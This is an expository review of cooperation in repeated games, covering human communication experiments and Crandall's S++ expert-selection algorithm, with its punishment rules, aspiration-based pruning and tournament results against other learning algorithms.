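In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can propose the permanent-punishment strategy by saying "I'll cooperate as long as you do". If the partner believes this and adopts the same strategy, and each round counts 0.8 times as much as the one before, keeping the promise earns 15 points in total, while breaking it immediately earns 9. The threat of future punishment therefore makes the promise self-committing.

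Repetition does not answer Aumann's objection, because a player who plans to defect still wants the partner to believe the promise. Being believed earns that player 9 points, compared with the 5 that each player gets if both always defect. Farrell and Rabin make the same observation about two firms that agree to restrict their output, where each wants the other to comply even if it plans to cheat. They add that the offer would become self-signalling if punishment left the cheat sufficiently worse off than if the two had never tried to cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma allows no such punishment, because a player who defects always gets at least 1 point. Repetition does mean that a player whose promise is believed earns more by keeping it than by breaking it, as long as the weight on the next round is above 0.5.

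The listener still has to decide whether to trust the speaker. Suppose the speaker will follow permanent punishment with probability *p* and otherwise always defect, and the listener is choosing between the same two strategies. Trusting a defector costs the listener 1 point in the first round, while trusting a cooperator brings a gain that grows with the weight *w* on the next round. Trust pays if

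*p* ≥ (1 − *w*)/(3*w* − 1),

provided that *w* is at least 0.5.

| Weight on the next round | Confidence needed to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | No level is enough |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 14% |

Messages are most useful when cooperation is possible but risky. For example, a message that raises the listener's confidence from 40 to 60 per cent changes the best decision at a weight of 0.6. It does not change the best decision at 0.4, where cooperating is never the better choice, or at 0.8, where the listener should cooperate even without the message.

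Players can also use messages to agree on a plan, such as who goes first in the Alternator Game. In Chicken, a mutual promise to yield becomes self-committing once the weight reaches about 0.24, but a player can instead use messages to demand a lopsided outcome.

### What happens when people talk to each other

People do not always follow these calculations. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of published Prisoner's Dilemma experiments and found that a model of pure self-interest usually did not fit the results. Such a model leaves out even simple influences, such as the content of the instructions.

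*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of the effect of communication on cooperation. The average effect was large, at 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average person who could communicate would cooperate more than about 84 per cent of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and only 0.46 for written messages. *Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), a larger analysis covering six decades of research, compared nine features of social dilemmas and found that communication and sanctions increased cooperation most.

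Agranov concludes that in social dilemmas, written messages that state only an intended action have little or no effect on cooperation, while free text works better and face-to-face talk works best. One reason may be that people use conversation to judge each other. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) found in *The Sources of the Communication Gap* that talking face to face increased cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attributed roughly 74 per cent of this increase to participants recognising how cooperative their partner was and acting accordingly. A machine that sends written sentences gives people much less to judge by, so the results for face-to-face talk are a poor guide to what it could achieve.

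The closest evidence for repeated games comes from an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), whose design *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) later adopted to study people and a chatbot. Participants played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, each with an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 points and mutual defection 17, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. Even in the condition with the best information, the signal showing each player the other's action was correct only 90 per cent of the time. In that condition, talking before the game increased cooperation by 53 percentage points.

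Talking before every round increased cooperation further, mainly because participants could return to agreements they had left incomplete. All participants in that condition used lenient, forgiving strategies. Balliet had found no significant difference between talk before a game and talk during it. Dvorak and Fehrler may have found one because the signals in their experiment were noisy, and players who cannot be sure what their partner chose have more to clarify.

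In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (2017), Aréchar, Dreber and colleagues tested whether talk can repair the damage done by mistakes. They had 312 people in Nottingham play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which each choice had a one-in-eight chance of changing to its opposite. Players saw the resulting actions but not the intended ones, and some could send messages each round. Players earned nothing when both defected. When both cooperated, each earned 2 points in one version and 1 in the other. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 4 points in the first version and 3 in the second.

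Messages increased cooperation when returns were high but at first reduced it when returns were low. After each round, the game continued with a probability of seven eighths, which would be enough to sustain cooperation in either version if nobody made mistakes. But mistakes also trigger punishment, so players have less future cooperation to lose by defecting. If punishment is permanent, a player in the high-return version can expect about 6.5 points from trying to cooperate and 5.4 from defecting in the first round. In the low-return version the figures are about 3.3 and 3.5, so defecting earns slightly more. Most participants rarely lied in either version, but when returns were low their partners did not believe them when they said they had tried to cooperate. Aréchar and colleagues suggest that such claims may even have made people more suspicious.

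*Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* provides further evidence that talk can backfire. Strangers made public statements before each round of an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some forms of communication did not increase efficient play and sometimes reduced it. Cooperation suffered even when participants could publicly commit to an action, although a binding promise should be easier to believe than a non-binding one.

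## How the learner chooses a strategy: S++

Promises and threats are of little use unless the speaker follows through on them, so an agent that talks also needs a dependable way to choose its actions. S# uses S++ for this. Crandall proposed S++ in *Learning in Real-Time in Repeated Games Using Experts* (2013) to cut learning time from thousands of rounds to tens. Crandall defined the algorithm in full in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (2014), then revised it with colleagues for their 2018 studies with people.

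Before the first round, S++ computes a set of experts from the description of the game. Every few rounds, it sets aside the experts that cannot meet its aspiration level, which is the average payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable. It follows one of the remaining experts for those rounds, and then moves the aspiration level towards the payoff it received.

### S, the learner inside S++

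S++ takes its name from a simpler algorithm called S. S repeats its last action if the payoff was at least as high as its aspiration level, the payoff it treats as good enough. Otherwise it picks an action at random. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) traces the rule to work on two-player games in the 1990s and, before that, to Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. S uses only its own actions and payoffs.

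Two copies of S can reach mutual cooperation without aiming for it. Suppose both have an aspiration level of about 2.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. Mutual defection satisfies neither, so both pick again. If one exploits the other, the exploiter is satisfied with 5 points, but the player with 0 picks again. Only mutual cooperation satisfies both, so they repeat it once they reach it. S should start with high aspirations because if both players started below 1, mutual defection would satisfy them too.

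Crandall and Goodrich showed that S reaches efficient outcomes against copies of itself in many games if the starting conditions are right, but that it cannot guarantee its maximin value in every game against every partner. Because S chooses single actions, it also cannot plan a rotation like the one the Alternator Game requires. S++ applies the same rule to experts, which can carry out such plans.

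### Turning a game into a list of compromises

To build its experts, S++ works out what a single planner would do if it controlled both players. The planner's reward in each round is a weighted average of the two payoffs:

*k* × (S++'s payoff) + (1 − *k*) × (partner's payoff),

where *k* is between 0 and 1. A high *k* favours S++ and a low *k* favours the partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner simply picks the outcome with the highest weighted reward.

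| Payoffs (S++, partner) | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 3.0 | **3.0** | 3.0 |
| 0, 5 | **4.5** | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | **4.5** |
| 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 leads to mutual cooperation. No weight leads to mutual defection, because mutual cooperation is better for both players.

When a round has several stages, the value of a pair of actions is its immediate weighted reward plus the expected value of the best continuation from the next stage. This is a standard planning problem, and computing time grows only moderately with the number of stages.

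S++ then adds plans that alternate between two of these solutions from one round to the next. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this produces average payoffs of (1.5, 4), (2.5, 2.5) and (4, 1.5). Crandall and colleagues exclude longer cycles because a partner would have trouble recognising them.

Alternation adds little in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it gives each player 2.5 instead of 3, but some games have no good fair plan without it. In the Block Game at *k* = 0.5, a lopsided outcome of 40 points to 10 has a weighted reward of 25, compared with 18 for the even split. At any other weight, one of the two lopsided outcomes scores even higher, so the planner never picks the even split. S++ can reach a fair average of 25 each only by alternating between the two lopsided outcomes.

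The planner needs the partner's payoffs, or at least an estimate of them. Crandall added random errors to these estimates in his 2014 simulations and found that S++ performed only slightly worse. He attributes this to the number of experts it considers. S++ can drop an expert that yields a lower payoff than it should, whereas an algorithm that computes a single plan from a wrong estimate has no better alternative to switch to.

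### Followers and trigger strategies

The 2018 version keeps five of the compromises. One is the closest to the egalitarian solution, which is (3, 3) in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two others give one player as much as possible while leaving the other at least the maximin value of 1. These are (4, 1.5) and (1.5, 4), since (5, 0) and (0, 5) leave one player with less than 1. S++ chooses the remaining two so that the payoffs of all five are as far apart as possible.

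S++ turns each compromise into two experts, a follower and a trigger strategy. The follower plays its part of the plan whatever the partner does. The trigger strategy plays the same part but punishes a partner who departs from the plan. For (3, 3), the follower always cooperates and the trigger strategy resembles a generous form of tit-for-tat. For (4, 1.5), the trigger strategy defects every other round and requires the partner to cooperate in every round. A partner who complies averages 1.5, slightly more than the 1 that constant defection would bring.

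S++ needs both leading and following strategies because its partner may do either. A trigger strategy works well with a partner who learns the best reply, since the best reply is to accept the plan. But if the partner also uses a trigger strategy and offers a different plan, each punishes the other for not complying, and one of them has to follow. A follower can accept the partner's plan, but it does badly with a partner who exploits it.

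Crandall's 2014 version computed 12 experts for the Prisoner's Dilemma, of which eight were followers and four were leaders (his term for trigger strategies). None of the leaders demanded (4, 1.5), because Crandall created leaders only for plans that a partner who remembers just the previous round would learn to accept, and such a partner would not learn to accept this one. The most demanding leader therefore offered mutual cooperation.

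### How long to punish

In the 2018 version, the learner punishes its partner by playing whatever minimizes the partner's best possible payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means defecting. The punishment continues until the partner has earned less since deviating than it would have by keeping to the plan. For example, the partner might deviate from (3, 3) by defecting and keep defecting during the punishment.

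| Round | Partner's payoff | Partner's total | Total if it had cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| First punished round | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Second punished round | 1 | 7 | 9 |

One round of punishment only cancels the partner's gain from defecting, so S++ punishes for a second round and then offers cooperation again. Unlike permanent punishment, this lets the players recover from a mistake, but a partner who defects throughout still ends up 2 points worse off than one who cooperated.

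A partner who cooperates in the first punished round gets 0 points, for a total of 5 rather than 6, and the punishment then ends. An impatient partner can exploit this by alternating between defecting and cooperating, just as it could against tit-for-tat. The punishment rule adds up points without discounting later ones, so it deters patient partners more reliably than impatient ones.

The 2014 version reaches the same result with a running total that Crandall calls guilt. The total rises by whatever the partner earns above its share of the plan and falls by whatever it earns below, and S++ punishes while the total is above zero. When the partner first departs from the plan, the algorithm adds an extra amount, equivalent to half a point in this game. A defector's guilt is then 5 − 3 + 0.5 = 2.5 points. Each round of mutual defection subtracts 2, so guilt falls to 0.5 and then to zero, again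 after two rounds. Without the extra half point, punishment would stop after one round and the defector would have lost nothing.

Punishing a partner can also lower S++'s own payoff. In each round of mutual defection, S++ gets 1 point instead of 3. In Chicken, punishing means insisting, which gives S++ 100 points if the partner yields and none if the partner also insists.

### The other three experts

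The maximin expert secures the maximin value, by always defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and always yielding in Chicken.

The model-based learner estimates how the partner behaves and calculates the best reply. In the 2014 version, it counts how often the partner has chosen each action after each outcome of the previous round. If the partner has cooperated in nine of the ten rounds that followed mutual cooperation, the learner estimates a 90 per cent chance that it will do so next time. It then looks for the strategy that earns most against such a partner, counting each later round 0.95 times as much as the one before. It soon learns to defect every time against a partner who always cooperates, but the same calculation favours cooperation against tit-for-tat, because the learner has recorded that the partner usually defects after the learner does.

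The last of the 13 experts in the 2018 version is a preventative strategy, which the article lists but does not describe. It comes from Crandall's *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (2014), a companion project on games with several moves per round.

### Discarding experts that promise too little

S++ gives each expert a potential, meaning the highest average payoff that it could reasonably be expected to earn. It then considers only the experts whose potential is at least equal to the current aspiration level α:

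eligible experts = {experts with potential ≥ α}.

Crandall (2014) defines a trigger strategy's potential as what it earns if the partner gives the best reply, while a follower's potential depends on what the partner has been doing.

| Expert | Potential in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|
| Trigger strategy offering (4, 1.5) | 4 |
| Trigger strategy offering (3, 3) | 3 |
| Follower of (3, 3) | 3 if the partner's recent play fits the plan, otherwise 0 |
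| Model-based learner | Expected payoff against its current model of the partner |
| Maximin expert | 1 |

The aspiration level starts at the highest potential of any expert, so S++ begins with its most ambitious plans and considers the others only when those have failed. This saves the time that other expert algorithms spend trying one poor expert after another. It also makes S++ easier to play with. Crandall points out that an algorithm that runs through many experts looks incoherent to its partner, who cannot tell what it is aiming for or how to compromise with it.

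The approach can hurt performance when the ambitious plans are unrealistic. Crandall applied the same pruning to an algorithm called EEE and paired it with Bully, a trigger strategy that always demands the plan with the highest payoff for itself. For the first 100 rounds, the pruned version did worse than plain EEE. The experts that did well against Bully had low potentials in some games, so the pruned version didn't consider them until the aspiration level had fallen far enough.

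Crandall proved that, under two conditions, either the best expert eventually becomes permanently eligible despite pruning, or the learner's long-run average payoff is at least that expert's potential. The conditions are that no expert's potential is lower than what the expert could actually earn, and that the threshold is the lowest aspiration level reached so far. The proof does not show that the learner will choose the best expert. Crandall's own program also used the current aspiration level as the threshold, which does not strictly meet the second condition, though he reports similar results either way.

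### Keeping an expert or drawing a new one

S++ follows the chosen expert for a stretch of rounds called an epoch and then decides whether to keep it. In Crandall's 2014 version, an epoch ends when a pair of actions occurs for the second time. If the players are cooperating steadily, each epoch is one round long. If they are alternating between two outcomes, each epoch is two rounds long, so S++ judges the alternation over a complete cycle. The 2018 article gives the length only as *m* rounds.

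At the end of the epoch, S++ keeps its expert with probability

min(1, (average payoff / aspiration level)^*n*),

where *n* is the number of different pairs of actions in the epoch. Otherwise it draws an expert at random from the eligible ones, and the draw may return the same expert. If the average payoff meets the aspiration level, S++ always keeps the expert. If the payoff is 3 and the aspiration level is 4, it does so with a probability of 75 per cent after an epoch with one pair of actions and about 42 per cent after an epoch with three.

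The sentence after the formula in the 2014 paper reverses the formula's meaning by calling this the probability of drawing a new expert. Crandall can't have intended that, because S++ would then abandon experts that nearly met its aspirations and keep the ones that failed badly.

S++ updates its aspiration level before it makes this choice:

new α = λ^*m* × old α + (1 − λ^*m*) × average payoff over the epoch.

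The learning rate λ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the aspiration level change more slowly. If payoffs stay the same for long enough, the aspiration level converges on them.

### An illustrative game

The following example uses made-up settings in the Prisoner's Dilemma. S++ starts with an aspiration level of 4, the learning rate is 0.9, and every epoch lasts three rounds. The partner resists the demand for (4, 1.5), so both players defect and earn 1 point per round. Since 0.9³ is 0.729, the first update gives

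0.729 × 4 + 0.271 × 1 = 3.19.

| End of epoch | Average payoff | Aspiration level | Best fair offer still excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 4.00 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 3.19 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 2.59 | No, (3, 3) is eligible |

After the second epoch, the trigger strategy that offers mutual cooperation becomes eligible. S++ is unlikely to keep its old expert, because 1 point is far below 2.59. But it may draw that expert again, since the demanding plan is still eligible.

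Suppose S++ draws the fair trigger strategy and the partner accepts. S++ earns 3 points per round, and its aspiration level rises to 2.70 after one epoch and 2.78 after the next. The level approaches 3 but never exceeds it, so S++ stays satisfied and never drops the fair expert. The demanding expert has a potential of 4 and remains eligible, but S++ doesn't draw a new expert while the current one meets its aspiration level. An algorithm that kept testing whether it could do better would sometimes defect and put the cooperation at risk.

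If the partner refuses instead and both keep earning 1 point, the aspiration level keeps falling. After the third epoch it is 2.16, so taking turns exploiting each other, for 2.5 points each, also becomes acceptable.

The learning rate largely determines how long this takes. Crandall used 0.99 in his 2014 simulations. At that rate, an aspiration level of 4 needs 41 rounds at 1 point per round to fall to 3, which would use up most of a 50-round game with a person. At 0.9, it needs four rounds. Faster learning would bring S++ to its fair offer sooner but would also lead it to give up on good plans after a few bad rounds.

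### Two overrides

The 2014 version has two rules that can overrule the pruning. One protects S++ from heavy losses. If S++'s total payoff ever falls too far below what the maximin value would have brought, only the maximin expert remains eligible. This guarantees that S++'s long-run average payoff is no lower than the maximin value, whatever the partner does.

The guarantee offers little protection in short games. Crandall measured payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 and allowed a total shortfall of 100. A player who is exploited in every round of this Prisoner's Dilemma loses 0.2 per round relative to its maximin value, so the rule would take effect only after about 500 rounds.

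Under the other rule, S++ follows the model-based learner if the learner is eligible and has earned at least as much on average as any other eligible expert. This corrects a flaw in S, which sometimes failed to find the best reply even to a partner who chose actions at random. But the rule can also interrupt successful cooperation. Every expert starts with the highest possible payoff as its record, so a learner that S++ has not yet tried looks at least as good as an expert that is already cooperating successfully.

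Crandall ran the enhanced algorithms with and without the overrides. In most cases the overrides reduced the largest shortfalls only slightly, and in many games they never took effect. The pruning accounted for most of the improvement.

### What S++ does in Chicken

Crandall and colleagues recorded which experts S++ followed in Chicken, a game that gives each player 84 points if both yield. If only one yields, that player gets 33 and the other gets 100. They tested S++ with three partners and averaged the results over 50 games with each.

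- **Another S++.** Each first tries to bully the other. The attempts fail, and both switch to experts that offer fair cooperation.
- **Bully.** This partner never stops insisting. S++ learns to yield, which is the best reply, and accepts 33 points per round.
- **MBRL-2.** This is a learner that models its partner and calculates a best reply. S++ quickly settles on experts that bully it and earns more than its partner does.

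All three results follow from a high starting aspiration that comes down only when payoffs are low. Suppose S++ starts with an aspiration level of 100 and both players insist, so every round has a payoff of zero. At a learning rate of 0.99, the level takes 18 rounds to fall below 84, where mutual yielding becomes eligible, and would take 111 rounds to fall below 33. If the partner gives in during the early rounds, S++ earns 100 and its aspiration level stays high.

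Crandall and colleagues also paired MBRL-2 with plain S, which did not learn to bully it consistently. S may choose any expert from the start, so it doesn't insist for long enough. The pruning rule that makes S++ consistent enough to cooperate with also makes it an effective bully, because S++ keeps insisting until yielding is the best option under the other learner's model.

### Exploiting weak partners

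According to Crandall and colleagues, the strengths of S++ include exploiting weaker competition, cooperating with like-minded partners and limiting its losses. Crandall set a similar standard in 2014, when he wrote that an ideal algorithm should eventually earn close to the maximum in Chicken against S and against a simple model-based learner. An algorithm can earn that much only if it refuses to yield and its partner yields in nearly every round.

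When S++ bullies its partner, the result is a complete failure by these studies' definition of mutual cooperation. If both players yield, the product of their gains over the maximin value of 33 is 51 × 51 = 2,601. If only the partner yields, the partner gains nothing over 33, so the product is zero. Compared with both players yielding, bullying earns S++ 16 more points per round and leaves the partner with 51 fewer.

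The most cooperative partners can fare worst. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, someone who always cooperates would accept the opening demand for (4, 1.5). Since 4 points is enough for S++ to keep the arrangement, the partner would be left with half of the 3 points they would get from mutual cooperation. A partner who resisted for long enough would get all 3. Whether S++ treats a partner fairly therefore depends on whether the partner can resist until S++ learns that it can't get more.

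There are reasons to design S++ this way. An agent that bargains for someone should look after that person's interests, and one that never presses an advantage may miss out on better terms that the other side would have accepted. S++ also can't determine in advance whether a partner who yields is being generous, has made a mistake or prefers this outcome to a fight. The same set of experts protects S++ from exploitation. Crandall and colleagues warn that removing experts tends to make the algorithm less adaptable, although doing so won't always reduce its payoffs with a particular partner.

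But a designer could make the agent fairer without removing any experts. If S++ started Chicken with an aspiration level of 84 instead of 100 and drew a fair expert first, a partner who accepted would keep it satisfied, and the choice rule would not lead it to try bullying. Bullying experts would still be eligible for the first draw, so the designer would also have to specify the opening expert. In the 2014 version, the designer would also have to change the preference for the model-based learner. With these changes, S++ would earn up to 16 points less per round against partners who would have yielded to bullying.

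The opening is also hard for the partner to interpret. In a 50-round game of Chicken, a partner who held out for 18 rounds and then got fair play would earn 32 × 84 = 2,688 points, compared with 50 × 33 = 1,650 for yielding throughout. Against Bully, holding out would earn nothing. For the first 18 rounds, Bully and an opponent that later plays fair could look the same, because both insist that the partner yield.

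## Comparing learning algorithms with one another

S++ earns more from partners who give in to its opening demands than from partners who hold out, so its results depend on whom it plays. Anyone comparing it with other algorithms has to choose the partners, the games and a measure of success. Most research on expert algorithms uses a measure called regret, which can be badly misleading in repeated games.

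### Regret and disappointment

External regret is the extra amount a learner would have earned by following its best expert throughout, if the partner had still made the same moves:

*R* = max Σ *u*(*e*, *b*ₜ) − Σ *r*ₜ.

The sums run over all rounds, and the maximum is over the learner's experts *e*. In round *t*, the partner plays *b*ₜ, the learner earns *r*ₜ, and expert *e* would have earned *u*(*e*, *b*ₜ) against the same move.

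But a partner who reacts to the learner would not have made the same moves. Crandall therefore proposed a different measure in 2014, which he called disappointment:

*D* = max Σ *u*(*e*, *b*ₜ(*e*)) − Σ *r*ₜ.

Here *b*ₜ(*e*) is the move the partner would have made in round *t* if the learner had followed expert *e* from the start. Dividing *R* or *D* by the number of rounds gives an average per round.

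Crandall illustrates the difference with 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat. Mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. These are the payoffs from the running example divided by five. The learner has two experts, "always cooperate" and "always defect".

| Average per round | Learner always cooperates | Learner always defects |
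|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Regret | 0.40 | 0 |
| Disappointment | 0 | 0.36 |

Against the defector, tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects 19 times, so the defector earns 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 points, or 0.24 a round. Cooperating against those same 20 moves would have earned only 0.6 points in total, so the defector has no regret. The cooperator does have regret, because it faces 20 cooperative moves and could have earned 1 point from each by defecting, if tit-for-tat had not retaliated. The defector therefore has less regret than the cooperator, even though it earned less than half as much.

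Disappointment doesn't have this problem. Its first term doesn't depend on what the learner did, so it is constant for a given partner, game and number of rounds, and a learner that earns more always has less disappointment. The first term of regret does depend on the learner's behaviour, because that behaviour influenced the partner's moves.

The drawback of disappointment is that a learner can't calculate it during play, because the learner doesn't know how an unfamiliar partner would have answered other moves. It can calculate regret from only the moves it saw, so it can use regret to decide what to do next. An experimenter can measure disappointment by restarting the partner's program and trying each expert in turn, but can't do this with a human partner.

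Disappointment is the same kind of shortfall that Loftin and Oliehoek used in their impossibility proof. Crandall also shows that no algorithm can guarantee that it stays low. His example is a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma who cooperates for 100 rounds and then defects forever unless the learner's moves matched a secret sequence. A learner that doesn't know the sequence will almost certainly end up with 0.2 points a round, while an expert that happened to play the sequence and then defected would have averaged almost 1.

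Low disappointment means little if the learner's experts are poor. A learner whose sole expert is "always defect" has zero disappointment against tit-for-tat, although it earns only 0.24 a round. The measure also ignores the partner's payoff, so in Chicken a learner counts as disappointed if it settles for mutual yielding when it could have bullied its partner.

### The 2014 tests

Crandall first tested four existing algorithms for selecting experts, giving each the same set of experts. One was S, the satisficing rule used in S++. Another, Exp3, picks experts at random but favours those with good records, and has a proven limit on its regret. A third, EEE, usually follows the expert with the best record and occasionally tries another. Each algorithm played ten games against 12 partners: four fixed strategies, four reinforcement learners and the four expert-selection algorithms themselves.

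Exp3 had the highest average disappointment of the four algorithms against every partner. S generally had the lowest, and it was the only one to get below 0.05 against all the fixed strategies within 1,000 rounds. None of the four did well against the reinforcement learners in that time. Adding the pruning rule, which turns S into S++, brought overall average disappointment below 0.05 for all four by round 1,000. The pruned versions still earned more than the unpruned ones after 50,000 rounds.

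Crandall's second test was a tournament among eight algorithms in 50 randomly generated games with three actions per player. Godfather, a trigger strategy that offers the Nash bargaining solution, had the highest average payoff over the first 100 rounds, although its lead over S++ was not statistically significant. By round 1,000, S++ was ahead of all six algorithms from earlier research. In the last 1,000 of 50,000 rounds it matched M-Qubed, a slow reinforcement learner that had led earlier long-run comparisons.

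Crandall then repeated the tournament with players who misjudged each other's payoffs. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.15 in one version and 0.30 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the errors for different outcomes are independent, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma would wrongly conclude that the partner prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation about 3 per cent of the time in the first version and 17 per cent in the second.

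The average payoffs of Godfather, Bully and the two Manipulator algorithms fell substantially in both versions. The Manipulator algorithms open with either Godfather or Bully and switch to a learner if the results are poor. S++ had a larger set of experts, which protected it from these errors. It could also return to an expert it had already tried, while Manipulator went through its few strategies in a fixed order.

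### Twenty-five algorithms in 144 kinds of game

Crandall and colleagues ran a much larger comparison for their 2018 article. They used every kind of game in which two players have two actions each and neither player values any two outcomes equally. A player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, so two players have 24 × 24 = 576 combinations of rankings. Many of these differ only in the order the actions are listed in, so there are 144 distinct kinds of game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

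The 25 algorithms included fixed strategies, strategies produced by simulated evolution, reinforcement learners and expert algorithms. They played games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and the team ranked them on six measures at each length.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Round-robin average | Average payoff across all games and partners |
| Best score | Share of partners against which the algorithm earned more than any of the others did |
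| Worst-case score | The algorithm's lowest relative score, which shows how well it limits its losses |
| Replicator dynamic | How common the algorithm is over 10,000 simulated generations in which successful algorithms spread |
| Two elimination tournaments | How well the algorithm does as weaker competitors drop out (two measures, with different formats) |

The last three measures change the mix of partners. An algorithm that does well only by exploiting weak partners should do worse as those partners disappear.

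| Algorithm | Round-robin rank at 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds | Mean of all 18 ranks |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
| Manipulator | 3, 2, 3 | 3.7 |
| Bully | 3, 2, 1 | 4.8 |
| Fictitious play | 2, 8, 14 | 8.1 |
| Q-learning | 17, 17, 7 | 14.4 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 11, 14, 22 | 15.3 |
| Exp3 | 19, 23, 11 | 17.2 |
| Random choice | 24, 25, 25 | 24.4 |

S++ came first in 15 of the 18 rankings and second in the other three. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, became competitive only in the longest games. Crandall and colleagues explain that generous tit-for-tat and similar strategies become less competitive in long games because they don't adapt to their partners, and that they work well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not across the full set of games.

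Algorithms designed to minimise regret also did poorly, even though regret minimisation is central to the best poker programs. The tit-for-tat example suggests that this is because an algorithm that treats its partner's moves as given does not account for the benefits of encouraging the partner to cooperate.

Bully's high ranking is harder to reconcile with an interest in cooperation, because it never adapts or compromises. It had the third-best mean rank and tied with S++ for the highest average payoff in the longest games. Its weakness was its worst-case score, on which it fell from 7th to 20th as games got longer. In Chicken, for example, two copies of Bully would both refuse to yield in every round and earn nothing. All six measures count an algorithm's own payoff but not its partner's.

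Learning speed also matters for algorithms that play with people. *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014), an earlier comparison of people and machines, examined eight algorithms playing copies of themselves in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Only fictitious play, a model-based learner and S++ learned quickly enough. In the 2018 comparison, S++ was the only machine-learning algorithm that quickly formed successful relationships with other algorithms across the full set of games.

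### Removing experts and changing the selection rule

Crandall and colleagues also ran three of the algorithms with simpler sets of experts. These versions show how much of S++'s performance comes from its experts and how much comes from the way it chooses among them.

| Selection rule | Mean rank with the full set | Mean rank with a simpler set |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| S | 6.4 | – |
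| EEE | 9.1 | 15.7 |
| Exp3 | 17.2 | 20.9 |

The selection rule and the set of experts both contribute, but the selection rule seems to matter more. S++ with simple experts ranked slightly above S with the full set and well above Exp3. Exp3 gained fewer than four places from the better experts, so a good set of strategies is of limited use to an algorithm that keeps switching between them. Mean ranks are a crude measure, though, because a difference of five places could reflect a large or tiny gap in payoffs. Crandall cites an earlier study of random games in which the best and worst of 16 algorithms were only 0.07 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

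### How far to trust the rankings

The winner of a tournament depends on which strategies enter. In Crandall's 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, if half the partners play tit-for-tat and half always defect, playing tit-for-tat earns an average of 0.395 a round and always defecting earns 0.22. If players who always cooperate replace the defectors, tit-for-tat earns 0.60 and always defecting earns 0.62, so always defecting now does better.

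In large tournaments, too, a strategy's rank can depend on which others take part. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reran a Prisoner's Dilemma competition from around 1980 in which tit-for-tat had done very well. Adding a few newer strategies changed the original entries' relative ranks only modestly, but when the pool grew to 272 strategies, several entries from the middle of the original table rose to the top. Godfather's rank also varied between two tournaments that used different games and partners. It led over the first 100 rounds in Crandall's 2014 tournament but came 11th at that length in the 2018 comparison, which lists it as generous tit-for-tat.

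The choice of partners is a particular concern for S++ because its followers and trigger strategies suit many of the partners in the pool. Crandall defends the choice by arguing that published algorithms are the ones an agent is likely to meet. S++ also did well against every class of algorithm in the 2018 comparison, so its success did not come from one favourable group. But none of the partners was a person, and S++ did not reliably cooperate with people in the team's tests.

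Players in the 2018 games also knew all the payoffs. This may have favoured S++, which computes its experts from the payoffs, over Q-learning, which cannot use the partner's payoffs. The 2014 tournament with misjudged payoffs partly answers this objection, because S++ kept its advantage when its estimates were wrong. But S++ still had estimates, and a person's preferences may be harder to discern than a number with random error added.

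Crandall invented S++ and led both comparisons, and his teams also prepared the competing programs. He reports choosing their settings in 2014 so that they would behave as their inventors intended and do as well as possible in the first 1,000 rounds. That is fair, but someone with no stake in the result might have tuned the programs differently. A few unlucky settings are unlikely to explain S++'s whole lead, because it led on so many measures, but I would put less weight on its exact margin over Manipulator.

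### Q-learners compared with people

A ranking of algorithms doesn't show whether any of them cooperates as much as people do. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared Q-learners playing each other with people playing each other in the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each player got 25 points when both defected. When only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. When both cooperated, each got 32, 40 or 48, and the weight on the next round was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95, which makes 12 combinations.

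With the standard settings, people cooperated more in all 12, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was clearest where cooperation was risky or not worthwhile for a self-interested player. For example, when mutual cooperation paid 32 and the next round had a weight of 0.75, cooperating was worthwhile only if the player was at least 81 per cent confident that the partner would use permanent punishment instead of always defecting. At a weight of 0.9, the required confidence fell to 22 per cent.

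The result depends partly on how the programmer sets up the learner. Q-learners that tried more random actions cooperated more than people when both the reward for cooperation and the weight on the future were very high, but still less in the other conditions. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) had found that Q-learners and people learn to cooperate under similar conditions. The two findings are compatible, since a change in the game can raise or lower cooperation in both groups even if one cooperates less throughout.

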